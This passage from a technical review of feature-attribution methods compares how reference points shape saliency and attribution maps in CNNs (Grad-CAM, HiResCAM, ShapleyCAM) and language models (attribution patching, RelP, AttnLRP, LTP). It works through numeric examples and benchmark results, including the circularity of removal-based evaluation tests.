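| HiResCAM | Varies by location | Varies by location | [0, 4; 0, 0] | 4 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0 | 1 | [0, 2; 2, 0] | 4 |

The average weights are the same as before, so Grad-CAM produces the same map. After the ReLU, this map highlights only the top-left location, although the entire change in score comes from the top right. HiResCAM highlights the top-right location, and its map adds up to the true change.

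XGrad-CAM is a compromise. It keeps one weight per feature map but computes it as an average that counts each location in proportion to its activation:

weight of map k = Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)·∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j) / Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

This choice is meant to satisfy two conditions. Sensitivity requires each channel's total to equal the drop in score when that channel is set to zero. Conservation requires the channels' totals to be complete. Both hold in the example, since removing A₁ changes nothing and removing A₂ lowers the score by 4. If the layers above are not linear, both hold only approximately. XGrad-CAM can still put the attribution in the wrong place, because it spreads a channel's total over all the channel's active locations. In the example, the bottom-left location gets half of the total though its weight is zero. The division also makes the method unstable before a ReLU, because positive and negative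 activations there can nearly cancel in the denominator.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for any network with one fully connected layer after the last convolution. The score is then w·A + b and the gradient is w, so the map consists of the products that the network adds up. HiResCAM has no such guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. Even when it is exact, it only divides the score among the locations of a coarse grid. Each location depends on a large part of the image, so enlarging the map does not show exactly which pixels mattered.

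One experiment measured the effect of Grad-CAM's gradient averaging in variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, trained without the pooling that would make Grad-CAM and HiResCAM equal. The measure was the distance between each Grad-CAM map and the exact contributions, on 1,449 photographs with 20 kinds of objects. For the ResNet, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition, so the experiment shows how much averaging changes a map but does not independently test HiResCAM.

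Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps. For dogs, the workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM highlight bigger 14% of the time. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines. For the ResNet, its overlap was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap is the wrong test of an explanation, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a correct map would then highlight the tracks. In chest scans, HiResCAM showed that a network had used the lungs to predict two lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

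In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image. Most methods in the CAM family still gave positive values to that part. Averaging can cause this, because a location with zero gradient still receives the average weight of its feature map.

### Measuring the change from a baseline image

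HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM still use the gradient at a single point. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, calls this their main weakness, because such a gradient measures local sensitivity, not necessarily causal contribution. The map therefore misses the effect of any saturated unit above the chosen layer. Explaining the score instead of the probability avoids saturation in the softmax, but Lucas and colleagues point out that saturation can occur in any layer.

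One remedy is to apply integrated gradients to the part of the network above the chosen layer, integrating from the baseline image's activations to the actual image's. But Lucas and colleagues note that the attributions then depend on how the network is built, because two networks can compute the same function with different hidden layers.

Their own method, RSI-Grad-CAM, blends the baseline image gradually into the actual one and runs each blend through the network. The activations follow whatever curve the blends produce, and the method adds up the gradient times each small change in activation:

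weight of map k = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∫ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j) dAₖ(i, j)

In practice, a sum over a finite number of blends replaces the integral. Summed over all channels, the integrals equal the difference in score between the two images, so the weights are complete apart from the factor 1/Z. The reference point is the set of activations from a real input, so the network can reach it.

RSI-Grad-CAM then multiplies each weight by its feature map, as Grad-CAM does. Since the weight already includes the change in activation, the activation counts twice. In the first two-map example, if the baseline image gives zero activation, the weights are 0.75 and −0.25, the same as for Grad-CAM, because both maps average 1. Doubling the activation in A₁ from 4 to 8 doubles its Grad-CAM value from 3 to 6, but quadruples its RSI-Grad-CAM value from 3 to 12. The map therefore exaggerates strong features, and its values do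 not sum to the change in score, even though the integrals do. Lucas and colleagues defend the method by its results rather than by axioms, and report better focused heatmaps and more stable computation than with Grad-CAM.

*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) computes a Grad-CAM map for each of the same blends, subtracting the baseline image's activations from the feature maps, and then averages the maps. The subtraction makes the displacement relative to the baseline rather than to zero. However, the method applies a ReLU to each map before averaging, so negative evidence from one blend cannot offset positive evidence from another.

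### Adding second-order terms

Another way to reduce the remainder is to extend the Taylor expansion. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, treats each location in the feature maps as a player in a game whose payoff U is the network's output. A location's Shapley value is the average change in U when that location's activations are added, taken over all orders in which the locations can join. Locations that have not joined have zero activation.

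If a first-order expansion replaces U, a location adds its activations times their gradients no matter which others are present. Its Shapley value is then its HiResCAM value. With the second-order terms included, the gradient ∇U gives way to

W = ∇U − ½·H·A

where A lists all the activations and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The method ShapleyCAM averages W over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does with the gradient. A variant, ShapleyCAM-H, keeps W separate at each location, as HiResCAM does.

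For U = x² at x = 3, gradient × input gave 18 instead of 9. Here W is 6 − ½·2·3 = 3, so the attribution is 3·3 = 9, which is correct. Software can compute the product H·A without storing H, so the method needs only one more backward pass. Explaining 50,000 images with ResNet-50 took Cai 40 minutes, compared with 30 for Grad-CAM.

The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero inside every linear region. ShapleyCAM would therefore give exactly the same map as Grad-CAM if it were applied to the class score of such a network. The two maps differ only because Cai explains a different output.

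### The output that ShapleyCAM explains

Cai found problems with both usual choices of output. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the Grad-CAM map for the "tiger cat" score also highlighted the boxer. Explaining the probability p instead removed the boxer. To show why, Cai writes E for the chosen class's score map before the ReLU and Eₖ for that of another class k with probability pₖ, and proves that the probability's map is

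p · Σₖ pₖ(E − Eₖ)

The subtraction removes areas that support competing classes. But when the network is nearly certain, pₖ is close to zero for every competing class and the map disappears. This happened with a photograph of an axolotl that the network recognised with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵.

Cai therefore adds the score and the logarithm of the probability, a combination called ReST:

U = s + ln p

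ReST's first-order map is E + Σₖ pₖ(E − Eₖ). The first term keeps the map from vanishing, and the second subtracts the maps of competing classes. The second term still shrinks as the network becomes more confident, so ReST does little to remove a competing object from the map of a confident prediction. The map also still changes when the same function is added to every class score, which is the problem Srinivas and Fleuret identified.

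In the first two-map example, with a second class fixed at −1.5, ReST rises by 2.11 between zero activation and the input. The first-order estimate of this increase is 2.04 and the second-order estimate is 2.07. Both maps are multiples of [3, −0.5; −0.5, 0], so they look identical after rescaling.

### ShapleyCAM on ImageNet

Cai tested the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with twelve networks, explaining the predicted class. The combined score in the table is higher for maps that are compact and stable and that preserve the network's confidence when only the highlighted parts of the image remain. The deletion score is the average percentage drop in the predicted class's probability when the highlighted parts are masked, so higher is better. Both methods explain ReST, using the feature maps just before the final pooling.

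| Network | Combined, Grad-CAM | Combined, ShapleyCAM | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, ShapleyCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.10 | 77.22 | 51.89 | 51.90 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.64 | 78.77 | 43.82 | 43.84 |
| VGG-16 | 78.14 | 78.25 | 38.68 | 38.76 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 80.64 | 80.70 | 37.90 | 37.83 |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 74.81 | 74.89 | 29.06 | 28.99 |

Random weights for the feature maps give 45.36 and 19.55 on ResNet-18. ShapleyCAM improves the combined score on all twelve networks, but only by 0.05 to 0.15 points. Small gains are expected because the layers above the pooling step are linear or contain only ReLUs, so the softmax is the only source of second-order terms.

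The choice of output matters much more. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-18, the results are:

| Output explained | Combined | Images with increased confidence | Deletion | Size of highlighted area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 77.80 | 23.72% | 42.20 | 27.58 |
| Probability | 76.38 | 21.41% | 38.89 | 28.87 |
| ReST | 77.10 | 33.77% | 51.89 | 38.84 |

The last row comes from Cai's main results because the separate comparison of outputs lists ShapleyCAM's almost identical numbers in that row. ReST does clearly better on confidence and deletion, but its maps also highlight a larger area. Keeping more of the image helps preserve confidence, and masking more of it lowers the probability further, so part of the gain may come from the larger area alone. The plain score does best on the combined metric, which penalises larger highlighted areas.

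Cai warns that these measures can mislead. A fake map that highlights every pixel except one scores almost perfectly on preserved confidence and stability. Some methods with good scores also fail a simple check, in which they are applied to "yellow lady's slipper", the class that ResNet-18 ranked least likely for the photograph of the cat and the boxer. Grad-CAM highlighted essentially nothing for this class, but methods that apply a ReLU before adding up the channels, such as LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, still highlighted the animals. As with the z⁺ rule, discarding negative values early removes the information that separates one class from another.

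Second-order terms make a larger difference when the layers above the chosen one are strongly curved. Cai also tested the four Swin transformers at an earlier layer, with a self-attention step between it and the output. On Swin-B, the combined score was 27.44 with Grad-CAM, 48.44 with ShapleyCAM and 48.24 with random weights. On the other three, ShapleyCAM also beat Grad-CAM but scored below random weights. Cai suggests that a polynomial may be a poor approximation of self-attention.

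## Reference points in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a score to every token that could come next. It represents each input token by an embedding, a learned vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To get one attribution per token, we multiply the gradient by the embedding entry by entry and add up the products:

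attribution of token t = Σᵢ eₜᵢ · ∂f/∂eₜᵢ

This is the dot product that Denil and colleagues used to score words, which gave 5 for the embedding (3, 1) and the gradient (2, −1). The separate products, 6 and −1, mean little by themselves, because rotating all the embeddings and adjusting the weights applied to them would change both products but not their sum or the model's output.

The calculation works for any vector inside the model, such as a layer's output, and gives one number per component. The implied reference is a vector of zeros.

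### Why a zero embedding is not an absent word

A zero embedding, which a language model never receives during training, can still take attention away from other tokens. For each position, an attention head computes a weighted average of value vectors from that position and earlier ones. The weights come from a softmax over attention scores, each of which is the dot product of the current position's query vector and the key vector of the position being weighted. If the layer has no biases, as in Llama models, a zero embedding has a zero key in the first layer and therefore a score of 0, which is higher than any negative score. If two other tokens have scores of −2 and −3, the zero embedding receives 84% of the attention. Its value vector is also zero, so the other two tokens contribute less to the average than they would if the token were absent.

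Shrinking an embedding towards zero does not gradually remove the token. The first layer normalises each vector before passing it to the attention heads, so halving an embedding's length leaves their input unchanged. The gradient at the actual embedding therefore gives little information about the model's output when the embedding is zero.

### A model trained with missing tokens

Some models learn a representation of missing text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from Guide Labs. Such models learn by restoring corrupted text. In the common masked version, training picks a noise level t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask token with probability t, and the model learns to predict the original tokens.

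Steerling-8B uses the learned embedding of the mask token as the reference for token attribution. The masking level t ranges from 0 to 1 during training, so the model is trained on texts with any number of masked positions, including fully masked ones. Masking one token or all of them therefore produces the kind of input the model was trained on.

A mask token represents an unknown word rather than no word. Masking "not" in "The film was not good" leaves a gap that could hold "very", "quite" or "not", so the reference is a blend of these possibilities. If the model can infer a word from the rest of the text, masking it changes the output little, and the word gets a low attribution even if it is important to the meaning. A first-order estimate is also a linear guess about a distant point, and training never covers the embeddings between a word and the mask. Models trained only to predict the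 next token have no trained mask token, so this reference is not available for them.

### Attribution patching

Interpretability researchers often want to know which components of a language model make it answer two similar prompts differently. For example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the answer becomes "John". A suitable output f to explain is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

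Activation patching tests one component at a time:

1. Run the second prompt and save the component's activation h′.
2. Run the first prompt, but overwrite the component's activation h with h′.
3. Measure the change in f.

This gives the exact effect of the replacement but needs a forward pass for every component. Attribution patching estimates it instead. Treating f as a function of this one activation and expanding it at h gives

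f(h′) ≈ f(h) + ∇f(h)·(h′ − h)

so the estimated effect of the replacement is

∇f(h)·(h′ − h)

One forward pass on each prompt gives h and h′ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The expansion point is h, the activation on the first prompt, and the reference point is h′, the activation on the second. With h′ = 0, the formula becomes gradient × input with the opposite sign. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes attribution patching as gradient × input rediscovered under a new name.

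Completeness doesn't hold across components in different layers. If one component passes its output unchanged through another, both get full credit for the same effect. Researchers therefore mostly use these attributions to rank components rather than to divide the output among them.

### Zero, the mean and a contrasting prompt

Suppose a component has the activation (3, 1) and the gradient there is (2, −1). Three common references give three different attributions, here written as ∇f(h)·(h − h′):

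| Reference | Activation h′ | Attribution | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 5 | What does the component contribute compared with no output at all? |
| Dataset mean | (2, 1) | 2 | What does it contribute beyond its average output? |
| Contrasting prompt | (4, 1) | −2 | What does it contribute to the difference between these two prompts? |

With zero as the reference, the component also gets credit for its constant part. Its average output of (2, 1) accounts for 3 of the 5 points on this prompt and every other. Later layers may depend on that constant, so removing it can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the prompt.

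The mean removes the constant part, but it depends on the dataset and may be a value that the component never takes. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on half the prompts and 4 on the other half has a mean of 2.

A contrasting prompt supplies an activation that the model produces on real input, but it restricts the explanation to what differs between the prompts. In the example with Mary and John, a component that signals "a name comes next" would have about the same activation on both prompts, so its attribution would be near zero even though the model needs it to answer at all. The method also requires a well-matched second prompt, which is easy to write for a template like this one but hard for an ordinary paragraph.

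### LRP rules for transformers

The basic LRP rules cover weighted sums and ReLUs. Transformers also contain normalisation layers, gated units and attention. The LRP rules adapted for transformers make each of these linear on the backward pass.

Outside attention, the rules are much the same as LibraGrad's corrections for image transformers. The rules treat the denominator of a normalisation layer as a constant and give half the credit to each of the two branches that a gated unit multiplies. For the activation function SiLU, which is s·σ(s) where σ is the sigmoid function, they treat σ(s) as a constant.

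Attention also multiplies two quantities, the attention weights and the value vectors. Holding the weights constant, as LibraGrad does, ignores any token or component that matters by changing where the model looks. AttnLRP, a 2024 method, instead gives half the credit to the weights and passes it back through the softmax. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, state its softmax rule as

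relevance of score i = xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

where xᵢ is an attention score, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight. This is gradient × input applied to the softmax, so its reference is a score of zero for every token. At that point the attention is spread evenly, not switched off. With scores of 2 and 0 and a relevance of 1 on the first weight, the rule passes back only 0.24. Much of the loss is legitimate, because the first token would still get half the attention if both scores were zero.

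### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP), a 2025 method, modifies attribution patching with LRP rules. It keeps the displacement h′ − h between the two prompts but replaces the ordinary gradient with the result of a modified backward pass. This pass uses the LRP rules for normalisation, smooth activations and gates, and holds the attention weights constant.

This combination mixes two references. The LRP rules are exact when the reference is zero, but RelP applies them to a contrasting prompt. For a SiLU unit at s = 2, the first-order estimates of the change in output are:

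| Reference | True change | Ordinary gradient | RelP rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| s = 1 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.88 |

Holding σ(s) constant uses the slope of the straight line from zero to the input. That slope is right for a comparison with zero, but the ordinary gradient is closer for a comparison with s = 1. The halving rule for products is also right for a comparison with zero but generally not for other reference points. For example, if the branches of a gated unit are 2 and 3 on one prompt and 1 and 1 on the other, the output changes by 5. The estimate from the ordinary gradient at the first prompt is 7, and halving it gives 3.5.

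RelP can still be more accurate overall, because errors in the ordinary gradient build up across many layers. Determining whether it is more accurate requires experiments.

### DynamicLRP

LRP software usually attaches a rule to each type of module, so a new architecture needs new code. Lee and Millan Arias point out that the AttnLRP library requires a separately modified copy of each model it supports. Their method, DynamicLRP, instead attaches rules to basic tensor operations, such as additions and matrix multiplications. Deep-learning libraries already record a graph of these operations for backpropagation, and DynamicLRP sends relevance back through the same graph.

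The graph stores only what backpropagation needs, which is sometimes too little for LRP. For an addition c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so the library doesn't save a or b. But LRP needs their values to split the relevance of c between them. DynamicLRP therefore creates a placeholder called a promise and continues down the graph until it finds saved values from which it can recompute a and b. It then calculates the split and applies the postponed steps.

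Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting the relevance of a sum among its terms in proportion to their absolute values. If c = a + b, with a = 3 and b = −1, and c has a relevance of 2, then a receives 1.5 and b receives 0.5. The basic LRP rule would give them 3 and −1. In a Taylor expansion, the basic rule corresponds to the reference point (0, 0) and the absolute-value rule to (1.5, −1.5). The sum is zero at both points, but only the first gives b negative relevance. Transformers add each layer's output to the vector it received, so this choice recurs throughout the network.

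With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP handled 99.92% of the 31,465 graph nodes in 15 architectures, including Whisper, a speech model, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On questions about a passage of text, its top-1 attribution accuracy, which considers only the highest-ranked token, was 93.70% for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large. Its main advantage is broader coverage, since it applies known rules rather than a new principle for choosing reference points.

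### Ranking components with a contrasting prompt

Arora and colleagues compared attribution methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the goal is to find which parts of a language model produce its answer. They used twelve combinations of task and model. The tasks include the Mary and John problem, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The methods attribute the answer to attention heads, whole feed-forward blocks (the layers between the attention layers) and the input.

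Each test keeps the highest-ranked components and overwrites the rest with their activations from a contrasting prompt. It then measures the gap between the model's scores for the two prompts' answers, scaled so that 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with everything overwritten. The main metric, CPR, is the area under the curve of this scaled gap against the share of components kept, from 0.1% to 100%. A random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25. Values above 1 are possible because overwriting components that oppose the answer can widen the gap.

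Arora and colleagues also report compactness, the share of prompts on which the model still prefers the original answer. This metric gives more weight to small sets of components. All the methods in the table use the contrasting prompt as the reference.

| Method | Gradient taken at | Backward pass | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | The original prompt | Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.15 |
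| RelP | The original prompt | LRP rules, attention weights constant | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | The original prompt | LRP rules, attention weights get credit | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 blends of the prompts | Ordinary | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 blends of the prompts | Ordinary | 1.30 | 0.47 |

RelP scores higher than attribution patching on average, but not in every case. On the Mary and John task, both methods score 0.25 on GPT-2, which is no better than chance, while on Llama RelP scores 1.11 and attribution patching scores 0.32. Letting ordinary gradients flow through the attention weights raises RelP's score to 1.41 on GPT-2 but lowers it to 0.41 on Llama. AttnLRP scores well on both models, with 1.40 on GPT-2 and 1.88 on Llama.

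Results from a method called GIM support the view that the softmax causes much of the trouble. If two attention scores differ by 7, the softmax gives the larger one a weight of 0.999, which barely responds to small changes in the scores. GIM divides the scores by 2 on the backward pass, which makes the derivative about 16 times as large in this case. GIM's CPR is 1.31, almost the same as AttnLRP's.

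Measuring the exact effect of overwriting each component of the original run separately avoids the linear approximation, but the resulting ranking has an average CPR of about 1.15, below AttnLRP's. The benchmark overwrites many components at once, and their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

Arora and colleagues propose Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a ranking for this purpose. At each training step, it picks a random number of components to keep, partly overwrites the rest, and adjusts the components' scores to preserve the answer. It reaches a CPR of 2.06 with the same contrasting reference, so something other than the choice of reference limits the first-order methods on this test.

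The modified backward pass has a much smaller advantage for individual neurons. On eight grammar and arithmetic tasks with Llama, the average CPR is 1.49 for attribution patching, 1.47 for integrated gradients and 1.63 for AttnLRP. In the main benchmark, the results of the weak gradient methods differed from those of Matryoshka Attribution mostly for whole feed-forward blocks, not attention heads.

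### Masking tokens in Llama

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) tests token attributions with zero as the reference. Its method, LTP, starts from the vector the model uses to score the correct next token and propagates it back to the input. A token's attribution is the dot product of its embedding and the resulting vector, the same form as gradient × input. During propagation, LTP splits the credit for a gated unit equally between its two branches. In attention, it gives half to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys.

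The tests replace embeddings in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with zeros. Disruption is the probability of the correct token when the highest-ranked tokens are zeroed, and recovery is its probability when only those tokens remain. The table shows the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve, so higher is better. The three datasets contain factual statements, questions about a passage and film reviews.

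| Method | Known 1000 (facts) | SQuAD v2.0 (questions) | IMDb (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient alone | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Gradient × input is barely better than a random ranking on two of the three datasets, even though the test removes tokens exactly as the method's reference implies. Its lack of completeness suggests why. Jantsch and colleagues measured how far the attributions were from adding up to the target score, relative to that score, and found an average error of 1.01 for gradient × input. We would expect an error of about 1 if the attributions nearly cancelled, as they do through layer normalisation. LTP's error was 0.73, so it is also far from complete.

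On the question-answering task, LTP is only slightly better than ranking tokens by their average attention weight, a method that uses no gradient. Its lead is largest for film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. The table includes no LRP method, so it doesn't show whether LTP improves on AttnLRP, whose treatment of the softmax it uses.

Jantsch and colleagues also used LTP to rank attention heads and neurons, again by setting them to zero. On the factual statements, LTP scored 123.50 and attribution patching scored 81.39. Ranking attention heads only by the size of their activations scored 92.77, so attribution patching's lower score should be interpreted cautiously. A comparison with exact activation patching on 1,024 attention heads is more convincing. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads.

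LTP worked best for tokens when it sent 50% to 70% of the credit through the values and the corresponding branch of the gated units. For components, the best share was about 20%.

### How much the reference point explains

The backward rule and the points where the gradient is computed explain most of the differences in these two benchmarks. With the reference fixed at the contrasting prompt, changing the backward rule raises the CPR from 0.46 to 1.32, and averaging ordinary gradients over ten points raises it to 1.30. With the reference fixed at zero, LTP scores more than three times as high as gradient × input on factual statements.

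The separation is not complete, because LRP rules contain local reference points. Arora and colleagues repeated their tests with zeros in place of the activations from the contrasting prompt. The strong gradient methods did much worse, and AttnLRP clearly outperformed expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path. With the contrasting prompt, those two had scored almost the same, at 1.32 and 1.31. This fits the SiLU example, in which the LRP rule is exact for a reference of zero but not for another prompt. Another possible explanation is that a path to zero passes through the region where normalisation layers change abruptly. The experiment changed both the reference and the test, so it can't show that one reference is better than the other.

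The two references also produce different model outputs. When every component takes its activation from the contrasting prompt, the model almost always ranks that prompt's answer above the original one. When every component is set to zero, it ranks the original answer higher about half the time, which is chance level. Attributions relative to the contrasting prompt therefore explain a change from one answer to the other, while those relative to zero explain how the model comes to rank one answer above the other at all.

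In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied integrated gradients within single layers of BERT, an older language model, using two different references. One was zero, and the other gave every token the vector of the token being explained. With the second reference, attention averages identical values, so its output contains no information from the context, whatever the attention weights. This represents "no context" better than zeros do. However, the explained token's vector is the same as its reference, so they have to estimate that token's own contribution separately.

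They judged each reference by whether separate attributions for the attention and feed-forward steps, once combined, agreed with the attribution for the whole layer. The reference for attention mattered most, with the identical-vector version giving the best agreement, and the reference for the feed-forward step made little difference. This test only checks that two calculations of the same map are consistent, so a map that passes can still be wrong about what would happen if a token changed.

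## Experiments that compare reference points

The most common test of a saliency map removes the features that the map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. A network needs a value for every input, so removing a feature means replacing its value. The replacement value is a reference point, and the test favours maps that use the same one. The language-model benchmarks have the same problem, because they overwrite components with the zeros or contrasting activations that the tested methods use as references.

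### A small case

The score 5x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ + 1 is linear in its three pixels, so a first-order map is exact for any reference. For the input (0, 8, 1), where 0 is black and 10 is white, the table compares gradient × input, the gradient times the displacement from white, and the gradient alone. The gradient alone gives the attributions relative to an input in which every pixel is 1 lower.

Each test changes the pixels one after another, from highest to lowest attribution, and adds up the three resulting scores. A lower total is better.

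| Map | Order of pixels | Replace with 0 | Replace with 10 | Lower by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | x₂, x₁, x₃ | −1 | 109 | 10 |
| Gradient × (input − 10) | x₃, x₂, x₁ | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Gradient | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 7 | 157 | 6 |

Each map wins the test that uses its own reference. All three maps are correct, so the totals say nothing about their accuracy.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that gradient × input is optimal for every linear model if the test sets features to zero. They conclude that the plain gradient is optimal if the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, but their proof has the order backwards. Adding a positive amount to a feature with a large weight raises the score, so starting with the smallest weights gives the lowest total. Subtracting the noise would give the order they state. Whether the noise is added or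 subtracted, the best order depends only on the weights, so gradient × input loses its advantage.

### Removal tests on photographs

Picard and colleagues also ranked more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They used 11 replacements, including noise, constant colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed so much between replacements that an experimenter could choose a replacement to favour a particular method.

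The reverse test, insertion, starts from a fully replaced image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Its ranking of attribution methods was more stable on this network, but about 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues measured this by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's features. They suggest that insertion mainly gives high scores to methods that quickly bring the image's features back close to those of training images. Earlier work had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but the resulting rankings still depended on the replacement.

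A good replacement should remove information and keep the image familiar, but none of the existing ones did both. A generative model can even restore the evidence that was removed. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generative model may fill the gap with snow again.

Picard and colleagues therefore generate an image for each network that brings the activations before its last layer as close to zero as possible. Grad-CAM's reference point is similar, but here an actual image produces the activations. Using this image as the replacement removed more information than other replacements that kept images about as familiar. The method makes the test more realistic, but a fixed replacement image still favours maps that use the same image as their reference, as the linear example shows.

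*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares references for path methods such as integrated gradients, and its results show signs of this circularity. The comparison uses an Inception V4 network and 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. One test replaced the highest-ranked pixels with an average value or blurred them. References drawn from uniform noise or from the training images did better than most others. A blurred copy of the input also did well, especially when the test blurred the pixels.

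A second test removed a box around the map's centre of mass. The references performed about equally, and only slightly better than a random map, perhaps because the object is usually near the middle of the photograph. The differences in the first test therefore depend on how one removes the pixels.

Retraining the network on images with the features removed answers the objection that the network has never seen such images, but it can also make the test count against a correct map. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A correct map ranks the first feature highest, but removing that feature barely lowers the accuracy of the retrained network, which can use the second feature instead.

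Two studies from 2026 suggest that the effect of the reference also depends on the attribution method. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, tested 500 ImageNet photographs on a ResNet18. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero reference, 0.272 with the mean and 0.304 with a blurred image. Their own method moves from the reference to the input by adding the image's coarse structure before its fine detail, and its score varied far less across references.

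*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared twelve references on a ResNet101 and the transformer EVA-02. The choice of reference had small effects, which differed between networks and metrics. The paper's method divides each change in output along the path according to the squared gradients, without multiplying by the displacement x − x₀, so a pixel with the same value as the reference can still receive credit. This may explain part of the lower sensitivity to the reference, but the method of Kim and colleagues keeps the displacement, so the path must matter too.

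### Tables and text

Haug and colleagues compared six kinds of reference on five tabular datasets with 11 to 561 features. They explained a small neural network with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over several references. They also explained a support vector machine with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. To test the explanations, they masked the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured the drop in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

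| Reference | Average result |
|---|---|
| Constant value | Competitive |
| Blurred copy of the input | Competitive |
| Input plus Gaussian noise | Competitive |
| Sample of the training data | Competitive |
| Uniform noise | Poor |
| Most distant observation | Poor |

The two poor references often did little or no better than a random one. Haug and colleagues suggest that references work better the more closely they match the data's distribution. The good result for a constant fits this explanation if the constant was zero, because the researchers had standardised the continuous columns, which made each column's average zero.

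Uniform noise did well as a reference on photographs but poorly on tabular data, even though the tabular test also masked features with noise. Choosing a reference that matches the test's masking values therefore doesn't guarantee a good result. No reference was best on every dataset, and all of them did equally well on a dataset of fraudulent card payments.

For text, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) reports that the choice of reference made little difference to integrated gradients, and uses zero as the reference. None of these comparisons includes references on the decision boundary, such as the neutral baseline or the points that informed baseline search finds.

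### Simulated data with known effects

Experimenters who generate their own data can check attributions against the true effects without needing a replacement value. Koenen and Wright (2024) did this in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* to find out why attribution methods disagree.

In one of their examples, the outcome is X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, and X₂ has an average of 2. For a case with X₂ = 2, gradient × input attributes about 2 to X₂, while integrated gradients with the average as its reference point attributes about 0. Both are right, but a ranking by size would put X₂ near the top in the gradient × input map and at the bottom in the integrated gradients map.

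Koenen and Wright found the same pattern in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The methods often ranked different features as most important for the same person. But when the researchers compared one feature's attributions across many people, those from most methods other than plain gradients rose and fell together. Koenen and Wright conclude that most of the differences in ranking come from the methods' different reference points.

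For their main test, they trained networks on 12 simulated features and repeated each setting 200 times. They measured the correlation between each feature's attributions and its true effects across 1,000 test cases. In another test, they used 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and checked whether those ten ranked highest.

| Method | Correlation, linear effects | Correlation, non-linear effects | Finding the relevant features |
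|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Poor | Poor | Nearly perfect for linear effects |
| Gradient × input | Good with standardised data | Moderate and unstable | Generally weak |
| Integrated gradients from the mean | High | High | Weak |
| Methods that average over training examples | High | High | Most reliable overall |

The plain gradient goes from worst to nearly best because the two tests measure different things. For a linear effect, the gradient is the same in every case, so it can't follow the feature's changing contribution, but its size correctly separates relevant features from irrelevant ones. Attributions relative to the mean follow the changing contribution but can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Suppose a relevant feature has a weight of 1 and lies 0.05 above its mean, while an irrelevant one has an accidental weight of 0.05 and lies 2 above its mean. Their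 attributions are 0.05 and 0.1.

The correlation test avoids circularity because adding a constant to a feature's attributions doesn't change the correlation. For a linear effect, attributions relative to zero and to the mean both correlate perfectly with the true effect. For the same reason, the test can't show which reference is right. It only measures whether a method's estimates follow the shape of the true effect.

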